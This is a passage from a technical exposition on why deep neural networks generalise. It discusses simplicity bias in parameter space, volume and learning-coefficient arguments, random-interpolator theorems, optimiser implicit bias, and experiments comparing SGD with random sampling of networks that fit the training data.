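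A network this flexible could also fit the true labels of the training images while getting nearly all of the 10,000 test images wrong. There are 10^10,000 ways to label the test images, and only a tiny fraction of them are mostly right. Training regularly finds one of these mostly correct labellings, so something besides fitting the training data must make them more likely.

### Spare units and free weights

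Even in a single unit, some functions take up more of the parameter space than others. Suppose a unit has two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if xa + yb + z is above zero and 0 otherwise. It can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two bits. If we draw x, y and z uniformly at random from −1 to 1, the unit computes "always 1" 27% of the time and "always 0" equally often. It computes "a or b" 4% of the time and "a and b" only 2%.

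Wider networks have a stronger source of bias toward simple functions. If all the weights leading out of a hidden unit are zero, the unit has no effect on the output, so the weights leading into it can take any value. Take a network with ten inputs, 20 hidden units and one output, in which each of the 220 weights is −1, 0 or 1. Suppose a function needs only two hidden units. The network computes it if the 20 weights into those two units have the right values and the 20 weights into the output do too, including zeros for the 18 unused units. The other 180 weights can take any of the three values, which gives 3^180 settings that compute the function.

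A function that needs ten hidden units fixes 120 weights and leaves 100 free. By this count, the simpler function has 3^80, or about 10^38, times as many settings. Ten working units can be distributed among the 20 places in about two billion times as many ways as two can, which reduces the simpler function's advantage to a factor of about 10^29. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) base a theorem on this kind of count in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*. The count covers only one way of building each function, and other settings may compute the same function in other ways, so the actual shares have to be measured.

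### Sampling random networks

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez and colleagues measured how much of the parameter space each function takes up in a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 output bits, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. They sampled up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared.

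Some functions appeared over and over in the ten billion draws. If all functions had equal shares, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. The share of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(89r), where 89 is the natural logarithm of the number of functions. This pattern is called Zipf's law. By this formula, the most common function takes up about 1% of parameter space and the thousandth about 0.001%. If the law held for every function, the shares would vary by a factor of about 10^39, but ten billion draws can only measure shares above about one in ten billion, so most of that range is an extrapolation.

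Valle-Pérez and colleagues measured simplicity with Lempel-Ziv complexity, which roughly counts the new patterns that appear as one reads the 128 bits from left to right. All the common functions had low complexity, and changing the distribution of the random weights made little difference. They used another measure of complexity for a four-layer convolutional network labelling 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found a similar relationship.

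### What the complexity bound proves

They also had a theoretical reason to expect this result, a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the chance that random weights compute the function f, K(f) is an estimate of the length of its shortest description, and a and b are constants that depend on the architecture but not on f. The bound holds because any function with a large share of the parameter space has a short description, so a function without one can't have a large share. Given the architecture, we can list the functions from largest share to smallest and describe each by its position in the list. At most 1,000 functions can have a share of 1/1,000 or more, so describing any of them takes about ten bits, plus a fixed length for the architecture.

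The bound doesn't guarantee that simple functions have large shares. It would hold even if every function had the same share, as Louis (2025) points out in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*. A function may also have a short description that is of little use to the network. Parity is probably an example. A one-line program computes it, but changing any single bit changes its output. Louis cites a proof that random networks with ReLU units (which set negative numbers to zero) are much less sensitive to single bits than randomly chosen functions are. So "simple" has to mean simple for the network's architecture. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, gives every short program a substantial share, but the bound is no evidence that neural networks do the same.

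Mathematicians have proved that some very simple networks are biased towards lopsided functions, which give most inputs the same label. Louis describes a theorem about a single unit like the one above but without the constant z. Under mild conditions on the random weights, the unit is equally likely to output 1 for any possible number of inputs. With seven inputs, it outputs 1 for anywhere from 0 to 127 of the 128 strings, and each total has a probability of 1/128. The function that always outputs 0 is therefore as likely as all the functions that output 1 for exactly 64 strings combined. A related theorem covers infinitely wide ReLU networks, where the bias becomes stronger with every added layer.

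### When the bias is too weak

Most standard networks favour simple functions, so comparing them can't establish that this bias is why they generalise. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the bias by changing the spread σ of the random starting weights in networks with tanh units. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. When the weights are large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs lead to unrelated outputs, which is called the chaotic regime. ReLU networks have no such regime, because multiplying all their weights by a constant mostly just rescales the output.

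The networks had seven binary inputs and ten layers of 40 units. Mingard and colleagues trained them on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit such a training set. Networks with σ = 1 made far fewer test errors than networks with σ = 8 when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. A learner that picked at random among all the fitting functions did no better than chance on any target.

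Networks with σ = 8 were still strongly biased toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as common as the average function. But this bias was too weak to offset the number of complex functions, which grows roughly as 2^K with complexity K. If each function's share of the parameter space is proportional to 2^(−K), every level of complexity gets about the same total share. If the shares fall only as 2^(−0.9K), the total for each level grows as 2^(0.1K). Functions of complexity 120 then take up about a thousand times as much space as those of complexity 20, and a random setting of the parameters that fits the data will probably compute a complicated function.

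Image classifiers behaved similarly. When Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, larger starting weights and extra layers both made generalisation worse. Changing the starting weights also changes where gradient descent begins, so these results alone don't separate that effect from the effect of changing each function's share of the parameter space. For the seven-bit networks, however, a calculation based only on these shares, without gradient descent, predicted how complex the learned functions would be.

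The share of the parameter space that each function takes up depends on the spread of the weights as well as the architecture. The same network favoured simple functions strongly with one spread and too weakly with another. A bias towards simple functions is useful only if the data are simple in a similar sense. Louis cites an estimate that images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, vary along only about 15 dimensions.

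### Volume around a solution

No one can sample a large network often enough to count its functions, but it is possible to study the space around a solution that training has found. Singular learning theory, which Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, describes how the volume of good settings shrinks as we demand a lower loss. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby settings with a loss less than ε above the minimum, then for small ε it is roughly proportional to

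ε^λ

The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient. For a single weight w with a loss of w², the loss is below ε = 10^−8 when w is between −0.0001 and 0.0001. With a loss of w⁴, w can be between −0.01 and 0.01, an interval 100 times as wide. The widths are proportional to ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/4), so λ is ½ and ¼ respectively. A lower λ means that more volume remains at very low loss.

The exponent λ is d/2 in a bowl that curves upward in all d dimensions. A neural network's loss is flat or nearly flat in many directions, which lowers λ. λ also depends on the training data, as *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) explains, so it isn't a fixed property of the architecture.

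The two-weight chain from the discussion of deep linear networks connects this geometry with the free weights of spare units. Suppose the network computes w₂w₁x, the target is cx, both weights lie between −1 and 1, and the loss is (w₁w₂ − c)². If c = ½, the settings with a loss below 10^−8 form two thin curved strips with a total area of about 0.00028. If c = 0, they form a cross with an area of about 0.0041, nearly 15 times as large. The simpler function, which always outputs zero, takes up more space because when one weight is almost zero, the other can take any value in its range. For a small loss threshold ε, the area scales as ε^½ in the first case, while in the second the crossing of the arms adds a factor that grows with log(1/ε).

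*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to estimate λ around a particular setting of the weights and applies it to image classifiers, language models and deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) compares such estimates with how far various methods can compress the openly available Pythia language models. The two were closely correlated, in some cases linearly, which supports reading λ as a measure of complexity. λ is less useful for comparing the total shares of the parameter space that two functions take up, because it gives only the rate at which volume shrinks near one setting. Solutions with the same λ can have very different volumes, as the two-weight chain illustrates.

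### Random settings that fit the data

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object to explanations of generalisation that rest on simplicity. Classical theorems connect generalisation to the simplicity of the whole set of functions a learner could choose, but a network that can fit random labels has too rich a set for them to apply. Newer explanations appeal instead to the simplicity of the one function that training found. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem links this kind of simplicity to generalisation, and that these explanations therefore make a substantial assumption, which is easy to miss because they use the same word.

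Theorems about random interpolators (parameter settings drawn at random from all those that fit the training data) answer part of this objection. They derive generalisation from volume in parameter space, under the explicit assumption that some small network explains the labels.

The proof by Buzaglo and colleagues imagines a learner that draws random settings until one fits all n training examples. Let p be the chance that a random setting computes exactly the same function as the small network. A setting of this kind always fits, so the learner needs at most about 1/p draws on average. In effect it chooses from a list of about 1/p functions drawn before it saw any data. A function that is wrong on a share t of all inputs fits n random examples with a chance of at most e^(−tn). If n is well above ln(1/p)/t, the list probably contains no function that bad which also fits. The exact theorem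 guarantees an error below t, with probability at least 1 − δ, if n is larger than

(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / t

In the network with 20 hidden units and three-valued weights, a target that needs two units fixes 40 weights, so p is at least 3^(−40). This means 550 examples are enough for an error below 10% with 95% confidence, whereas a standard bound that treats all 3^220 settings alike requires about 2,450. The theorem also proves a version of the volume hypothesis, the claim that most of the space of settings that fit the training data is occupied by settings that generalise well. Among the settings that fit, the share that generalise poorly falls exponentially with the number of examples.

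The assumption is hard to check for real tasks. Buzaglo and colleagues apply a version of the bound to ResNet-18, a convolutional network with more than 11 million weights that misclassifies about 30% of new ImageNet pictures. The bound would allow an error rate this low if a similar network with about 241,000 weights could label every picture correctly. Nobody knows whether such a network exists, and gradient descent might not find it even if it does.

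Their count of settings requires weights with a limited set of values. If weights vary continuously, the probability of drawing an exact zero or copying the small network exactly is zero. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) solves this problem by allowing approximate copies. Some units of the large network form the copy, with each weight in a narrow interval around its value in the small network. The remaining units have strongly negative constants and receive almost no input from the copy, so they output zero. The weights leading out of them, which are most of the weights in a wide network, can then take any value in the allowed range.

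For a random interpolator, the chance that the prediction on a new input is off by more than a fixed tolerance is then, up to logarithmic factors, at most about

wdWD / n

where w and d are the width and depth of the small network, W and D are those of the large one, and n is the number of training examples. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the product is 300,000, while the large network has about nine million weights. The logarithms and constants push the number of examples needed well above 300,000, so the result is more informative about how the requirement grows. Doubling the width of the large network doubles it, although the number of weights quadruples.

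Madhow and Wang also allow m of the n training labels to be wrong, which changes the rate to W(wD + m)d/n. Their proof adds a part to the small network that produces a narrow spike at each wrongly labeled input and leaves the other predictions unchanged. This part of the guarantee is weak, because in the example above it gives no useful bound unless fewer than about one label in 3,000 is wrong. Real networks can tolerate many more wrong labels, since Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy on new images fell only gradually as they corrupted more of the labels.

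The guarantees in these theorems depend on the data, so they avoid the problem that random labels pose for classical theory. If a small network fits the true labels, most parameter settings that fit them generalise. No small network fits random labels, so the theorems give no guarantee for them, even with the same architecture. However, the theorems apply to settings drawn at random, and gradient descent may arrive at different ones among those that fit.

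### The chance of drawing a trained network

A function can take up much more of the parameter space than other functions and still be extremely rare. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated how likely it is that random starting weights would behave like a trained model. They defined a neighbourhood around the trained weights in which the model's predicted probabilities hardly change. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimated the chance that random starting weights would fall in this neighbourhood at about one in 10^360,000,000.

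That is nearly 12 zeros per weight, which is suspiciously many, because picking every weight evenly at random from its possible 16-bit values would reproduce the exact trained model about once in 10^150,000,000 attempts. The two calculations don't contradict each other, since they draw weights from different distributions, and training may have moved many weights to values that are rare at the start. But the estimate may also be far too low. The method measures how far the weights can move from their trained values in random directions before the predictions change. A few very long directions can account for most of the volume, and random directions nearly always miss them. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this problem by favouring flat directions, but they say it is still unclear how accurate their figures are.

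Comparisons between networks may be more reliable than the absolute numbers. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, and a second with an extra term in the loss that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both fit their training data, but the second generalised worse and ended up with a smaller neighbourhood. Its neighbourhood was the larger of the two for much of training, but became the smaller at around step 30,000, when the network also began to do much worse on new images.

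One result doesn't fit well with singular learning theory. In the language model, the volume of the neighbourhood grew with the permitted change in predictions about as fast as in a bowl that curves in every direction, with an exponent near half the number of weights. Estimates of λ based on the training loss are lower. Scherlis and Belrose suggest this may be because keeping all of a model's predictions nearly the same is stricter than keeping its loss low, or because their use of the starting distribution cuts off the flat directions.

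Even if the estimate for Pythia is wrong by hundreds of thousands of orders of magnitude, no amount of sampling random starting weights would find such a model. A bias towards simple functions therefore can't replace the gradient. If volume helps decide which solution training finds, it must do so by making gradient descent more likely to end in a large region than in a small one.

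## How much the optimiser matters to what is found

Two optimisers can start from the same weights, fit the same data perfectly and learn different functions. The theorems about random interpolators don't account for this because they make no distinction between weight settings that fit the data. Since 2020, several groups have tried to measure how much real optimisers add. Their results conflict and seem to depend on the number of training examples, the shape of the network and the range of the starting weights.

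### Three perfect fits to one example

Suppose a model with two weights, a and b, outputs ax₁ + bx₂, and its only training example has x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and a correct output of 2. Any weights with 2a + b = 2 fit the example perfectly, so the perfect fits form a line. If the error is r = 2a + b − 2 and the loss is ½r², the slopes of the loss are 2r for a and r for b.

Gradient descent therefore always moves a twice as far as b. From (0, 0) it passes only through points of the form (2t, t), where the output is 5t. The output reaches 2 at t = 0.4, where a = 0.8 and b = 0.4. With a step size of 0.1, the first step leads to (0.4, 0.2) and the next to (0.6, 0.3), and each step halves the error.

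A sign step moves every weight by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. If a and b start at zero, they stay equal, so the output is 3a, and the search ends at (0.67, 0.67) if the steps shrink towards the end. Adam follows the same line because it divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients, which cancels the factor of two between the gradients of a and b.

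If we now write a = u² and b = v² and let gradient descent adjust u and v, the slopes become 4ru and 2rv. Each variable therefore grows in proportion to its own size, and u grows at twice the percentage rate of v. With small steps, when v has grown by a factor of k, u has grown by a factor of k². If both start at 0.001, u grows about a thousandfold to reach 1, while v grows only about 32-fold, to 0.032. The search ends near a = 0.9995 and b = 0.001, and smaller starting values bring it closer to (1, 0).

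| Search | Weights reached | Quantity that is smallest there, among all perfect fits | Output for x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on a and b | (0.8, 0.4) | Sum of squared weights | 0.4 |
| Sign steps on a and b | (0.67, 0.67) | Size of the largest weight | 0.67 |
| Gradient descent on u and v | (1, 0) | Sum of the sizes of the weights | 0 |

All three have zero loss, but they give different predictions on new inputs. If x₂ has no effect, the last one is right, and for other tasks one of the others may be better. The update rule and the parametrisation both affect which solution is found, and they interact. Sign steps on u and v keep u equal to v and again lead to (0.67, 0.67), so the new parametrisation makes no difference with that rule. The starting point also matters, since gradient descent from (0, 2), which already fits, does not move. A random interpolator with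 a and b between −1 and 1 could land anywhere on the line from (0.5, 1) to (1, 0).

### Small weights, wide margins and low rank

Researchers call an optimiser's tendency to reach some perfect fits rather than others its implicit bias, "implicit" because nobody has added a penalty to the loss. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports a common belief that this bias is a key reason networks generalise. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) lists three of the main results, on small weights, large margins and low rank.

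For a linear model with squared error, gradient descent from zero finds the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Every step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so the final weights are a combination of those inputs. Any other perfect fit differs from this one by a vector perpendicular to all the training inputs, so by Pythagoras's theorem its sum of squares is larger. In the example, the perfect fits are (0.8, 0.4) + s(1, −2), and their sum of squares, 0.8 + 5s², is smallest at s = 0.

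Classifiers usually train on a different loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is a score that is positive when the label is right. This loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing even after the classifier gets every training example right, while their direction converges. If two examples have scores of 5 and 6, the loss is about 2.7 times as steep at the lower score. Once the weights have doubled and the scores are 10 and 12, it is 7.4 times as steep. The examples nearest the boundary therefore increasingly determine how the weights change, and a linear classifier approaches the boundary with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance from the nearest training example. Soudry and colleagues proved this in 2018 for data that a straight boundary can separate.

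The result about rank concerns deep linear networks, which multiply several tables of weights together. A table has rank one if all its rows are multiples of a single row, and low rank if a few rows are enough to build the rest. When gradient descent starts from small weights, it tends towards a product of low rank. As with u and v, a product of small factors grows faster the larger it already is, so strong patterns finish growing before weak ones have grown much.

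For ordinary networks, a popular idea is that the noise in SGD keeps it out of sharp minima, where the loss rises steeply on all sides, and that flat minima generalise better. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, compared training with small and large batches of examples. The curvature in the sharpest direction differed by a factor of 11.8, but the test error by only 1.61 percentage points. Sharpness is also hard to interpret, because it can change while the function stays the same. In the two-weight chain, the settings (1, 1) and (2, ½) compute the same function, but the curvature in the sharpest direction is 2 at the first and 4.25 at the second.

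### SGD compared with random sampling

To test whether SGD's implicit bias matters much, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the functions that SGD finds with those of a random interpolator. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Once it made no errors on its 10,000 training images, it labelled 100 test images, which can be labelled in about 10^30 ways. They repeated the training a million times from new starting weights to estimate how often SGD arrives at each labelling.

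For a random interpolator, the chance of computing a function f that fits the training data S is

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(f) is the share of parameter space that f takes up and P(S) is the combined share of all functions that fit. In statistics this is a Bayesian posterior. Random guessing would almost never fit 10,000 images, so Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a formula for the outputs of random networks that becomes exact as their width goes to infinity.

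The two distributions were very similar. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the random interpolator. The distributions shared 913 labellings, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random interpolator's probability. A few tens of labellings made up 90% of each distribution. Mingard and colleagues also found close agreement for other optimisers, including Adam, for convolutional networks, and for a network that classified film reviews. They concluded that the parameter-function map is the main source of inductive bias and that the optimiser makes smaller corrections.

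This comparison depends on how well a formula for infinite width describes finite networks. Mingard and colleagues mention another group that sampled networks of ordinary width and found larger differences from SGD. The comparison also required the Gaussian process to give outputs close to −1 or 1, not just outputs with the right sign. That excludes many parameter settings that only just get the labels right, and those settings mattered when other groups sampled real networks.

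### Guessing until the labels fit

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) avoided the approximation by drawing random weights until a network labelled every training example correctly. This method, called guess-and-check, gives a truly random sample of the networks that fit the training data. With very small training sets, guess-and-check and another gradient-free search both reached test accuracy comparable to that of SGD. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis to explain this, and argued that good generalisation does not depend strongly on the optimiser.

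Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and traced the agreement to an unusual choice of starting weights. They trained a small convolutional network on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and collected 2,000 perfect fits with each method. When the starting weights were spread evenly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guessing averaged 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that are standard in practice, SGD reached 96.3% and guessing did not improve.

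The scale of the weights matters a great deal for SGD but makes no difference to guessing, because it only rescales the outputs of a ReLU network. In SGD, large weights give large outputs, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the labels are right. The gradient then nearly vanishes, and training stops before it has widened the margin. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted all 16 images, and accuracy on new images rose in almost every case.

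Peleg and Hein also disputed the earlier conclusion about width. Chiang and colleagues had compared networks with similar losses, after dividing each network's outputs by a measure of the size of its weights, and found that wider random networks generalised better. Peleg and Hein divided instead by an estimate of how steeply the outputs change with the input, and found that wider random networks generalised worse. Average accuracy, which needs no such correction, stayed about the same for guessing as the network grew wider but rose for SGD. Extra layers reduced accuracy for guessing, and either reduced it or left it unchanged for SGD. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the effect of depth to the architecture and the benefit of width to SGD.

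This is good evidence that SGD adds something, but only for tiny training sets. The largest had 32 examples, and randomly guessing between two labels gets all 32 right about once in four billion attempts. Random interpolators might do much better with more data.

### Larger training sets

Random guessing is impractical for larger training sets, but physicists have methods for estimating the volume of regions too small to hit by chance. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) applied one of these methods to a small network that had to separate points on a spiral. Most of the parameter volume that fitted the training data gave very high test accuracy, and this accuracy was higher in deeper networks.

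Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, extended the approach to four kinds of task. They treated the weights as the positions of atoms and the loss as their energy, then used molecular simulation methods to estimate the volume of parameter space at each combination of training loss and test performance. Entropy here means the logarithm of that volume. At low training loss, the typical network matched or outperformed networks trained with SGD. The advantage was larger in narrow networks and faded at a width of 1,000 units.

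A related study, *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, found that typical fits have a larger advantage in networks that grok, meaning networks that begin to generalise long after they fit their training data. It compares gradient-based training to cooling a liquid so fast that it sets as glass instead of forming a crystal. For a long time, the optimiser's bias in these networks seems to lead to fits that generalise worse than typical ones.

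### Opposite effects of width and depth

These experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which differences matter. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, therefore studied a problem simple enough for proofs. The learner has to recover a table of numbers W* of low rank from n measurements, each a weighted sum of the table's entries. It represents its answer as a product,

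W = W_d ⋯ W₂W₁

with d tables of weights, and the width k is the number of units between one table and the next. Some versions add a non-linear function between the tables. In their experiments W* had 25 entries and rank one, and there were 15 measurements. A table of that size and rank has only nine free numbers, so 15 measurements can be enough for a learner that favours low rank, but they leave most other learners with countless perfect fits.

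As the width grows, guess-and-check gets worse until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. This happens because the entries of W, each a sum of many random terms, become independent normal variables. The two-weight example shows why independence is a problem. If a and b are independent normal variables with equal spread, then 2a + b and a − 2b are independent too, so learning that 2a + b = 2 leaves a − 2b as uncertain as before. Gradient descent from zero instead sets a − 2b to 0. In the matrix problem, an earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent from small weights recovers W* at any width, if there are two linear layers and the measurements are suitable. According to Alexander and colleagues, this is the first proven case of guess-and-check doing worse than gradient descent.

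Depth has the opposite effect. When many random matrices are multiplied together, differences in how much they stretch each direction compound. If one direction is stretched 20% more than all the others at every layer, it is about 9,000 times as long as they are after 50 layers, and the product is close to rank one. A random deep network is therefore already biased towards the low-rank solutions that suit this task, and the chance that guess-and-check fits the data but generalises badly falls in proportion to 1/d. This theorem assumes linear layers and a W* of rank one. The same bias could be a handicap for a target of higher rank.

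The theorem on width keeps the number of measurements and the required precision of the fit constant while the network grows. It doesn't rule out that a stricter fit would make guessing work at each width, and it doesn't cover ReLU units. It also doesn't contradict Madhow and Wang's guarantee for random interpolators, which requires more examples as the large network gets wider and so doesn't apply when the width grows and the data stay the same. Yang and colleagues' result that the advantage of typical networks fades with width is also consistent with the theorem.

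### Counting the networks that fit

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the experiments disagreed mainly because they used different numbers of training examples. Peleg and Hein had used at most 32, while Yang and colleagues had generally used more, from 40 points to 2,500 images. To cover the range between, Pakman and colleagues had to find typical fits to as many as 600 images in ten categories without relying on random draws.

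They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists introduced in 2001. Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings that give A correct answers on the training set and Q on the test set. The algorithm starts with the same estimate of g for every combination and takes a random walk through the settings. Each step proposes flipping a few of the weights, which are all +1 or −1, and accepts the change from (A, Q) to (A′, Q′) with probability

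min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′))

It then multiplies the estimate for the walk's current combination by a factor f. Suppose one combination has a million times as many settings as another. The walk at first visits the larger one far more often, but each visit raises its estimate and makes the next visit less likely. Once its estimate is a million times the other's, the walk spends equal time in both. When visits are roughly even, the algorithm replaces f with its square root to make finer corrections. The longest runs took nearly a billion steps per walk and 645 hours.

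The number of settings that fitted every training image peaked at one test accuracy and fell steeply on either side, so a setting picked at random from among them would almost certainly have an accuracy close to that value. The table compares this accuracy with that of gradient training for the network of 75,958 weights described at the start.

| Data set | Training images | Random fit (%) | Gradient descent (%) | SGD (%) |
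|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| Digits (MNIST) | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| Digits (MNIST) | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

For digits, gradient descent's lead over random fits shrank from 30.2 points to 13.5. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias is essential when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. SGD's random noise can't be the source of the advantage here, because gradient descent without it did better in every row.

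More training data did not consistently narrow the gap. With a deeper network, gradient descent's lead on digits fell to 8.3 points at 300 images and then rose to 12.6 at 600. In the table, random fits to the digits made 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600, while for clothing the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Gradient training was still ahead in every experiment, so Pakman and colleagues did not reproduce the cases in which typical networks beat SGD. Yang and colleagues' smallest training set, with 40 points, was also close in size to Peleg and Hein's largest, so the amount of data is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement.

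Pakman and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are small and that two-valued weights differ from the continuous weights of ordinary networks. Gradient descent also can't make small changes to a weight that can only be +1 or −1, so they kept a continuous version of each weight for the updates. Doubling the width of a layer improved the random fits in five of six comparisons, which differs from the effect Peleg and Hein found. One doubling is a weak test of a theorem about very wide networks, but the result suggests that no simple rule about width holds for all networks.

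### What volume can explain

Pakman and colleagues' own results partly support the volume hypothesis, but they object to it as a basic explanation, calling it "either tautological or ill-defined". Whether a setting generalises well depends on the test examples, which the training data and architecture don't determine. In the two-weight example, (1, 0) generalises perfectly if x₂ has no effect and badly if it does, although its volume is the same in both cases. If "good" means high test accuracy, the statement that most fits are good only repeats that random fits do well.

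One objection to the volume hypothesis is that simplicity bias is a better starting point. The share of random settings that compute each function is well defined before anyone chooses a task, and networks generalise well if the task happens to suit the functions with large shares. The objection is fair, but the volume hypothesis still stands as an empirical claim about a particular task, which is how Pakman and colleagues tested it. Anyone making such a claim also has to specify how the weights are drawn, because a change of parametrisation can alter the volumes as well as the path of gradient descent. For example, if u is uniform between 0 and 1, then a = u² is below 0.25 half the time, whereas an a drawn uniformly from the same range is below 0.25 only a quarter of the time.

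### Differences that test accuracy can miss

All of these comparisons judge networks by their performance on data like the training data. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that this is too narrow, because optimisers can produce networks that differ in other ways. They write many optimisers in the common form

θ ← θ − ηP∇L(θ)

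where P, the preconditioner, is a table that rescales the gradient. Adam's table is diagonal, so it adjusts each weight separately. Shampoo, another optimiser, uses a fuller table that also takes account of how a change in one weight affects the slope for others. Pascanu and colleagues expected this to avoid wasted movement, and so to leave more of the network free for later tasks.

In one experiment, small networks with identical starting weights were trained on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels scrambled differently. The network trained with Shampoo ended with a higher average accuracy over the three than those trained with SGD or AdamW, a variant of Adam. Its hidden units also varied along fewer dimensions. In another experiment, a network learned the digits two at a time. After training with Adam, it did well only on the last pair, and lowering Adam's step size didn't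 help. With Shampoo, it still recognised some of the earlier digits.

Their other example, power-propagation, generalises the a = u² trick. It replaces each weight θ with φ|φ|^(α−1), where α is greater than 1, and trains φ. Weights near zero then change very slowly, so training relies on the larger ones, and many of the small ones can be deleted afterwards with little loss of accuracy. Pascanu and colleagues point out that a preconditioner can have the same effect without the substitution. In the two-weight example, a small gradient step on u changes a by 4a times as much as the same step on a would, so scaling each weight's gradient by four times the weight gives the same path. Power-propagation works much less well with ordinary Adam, just as sign steps on u and v removed the preference for (1, 0).

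Pascanu and colleagues present these examples as something like thought experiments, and networks this small are weak evidence about large models. They consider the objection that if changing the optimiser is equivalent to changing the parametrisation, researchers could keep one optimiser and put every bias into the model. They accept the equivalence but reply that some biases are easier to build into the optimiser. Changing the optimiser may be the only practical option with a large pretrained model, since whoever fine-tunes the model can't redesign its architecture but can choose how to update its weights.

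## Whether training finds programs

Two networks can give the same answer to every question even if one looks the answers up in a stored table and the other calculates them. Many researchers who look inside trained networks think that training tends to find networks that calculate, and that this is why networks generalise. On this hypothesis, deep learning is a search for simple programs that explain the data, and gradient descent makes the search practical, though nobody fully understands how.

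A program, in this sense, is a function built from small operations that each take only a few inputs, like the logic trees described earlier. Without this limit, a single operation could take all the inputs at once and be a table with an entry for every case. The hypothesis is about the weights. It treats the architecture as something like a blank circuit board, on which training wires up a particular circuit. Any network's forward pass is also a program in the trivial sense that a computer runs it, whatever its weights are.

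### An ideal that no computer can run

The hypothesis takes its standard from Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It predicts a sequence by considering every program that could have produced it and giving shorter programs more weight. For a sequence x, the total weight is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the program's length in bits. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the sequence x followed by a 1. Suppose x is 01010101, a 20-bit program repeats "01" for ever, and a 50-bit program prints the same eight bits and then only zeros. The shorter program gets 2^30 times the weight, or about a billion times, so the method expects the pattern to continue.

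Solomonoff induction has a guarantee that holds wherever the data come from. Its total loss, measured in bits, exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most about the length of that predictor's shortest program. If a 1,000-bit program predicts a sequence well, Solomonoff induction loses at most about 1,000 bits more than that program over the whole sequence. For a sequence of a million symbols, that is a thousandth of a bit per symbol on average.

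No computer can calculate M(x) exactly. A program that has printed nothing after a trillion steps might still print x later, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever finish. A time limit on each program removes this obstacle, but there are still too many programs to run. About 10^301 programs are 1,000 bits long, which is only 125 characters of text. If training does something similar, it must do so without running every program.

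### Addition on a circle

The best evidence that training can find a program comes from a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, which subtracts 113 from any sum of 113 or more. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had reported this delayed generalisation, called grokking, in 2022.

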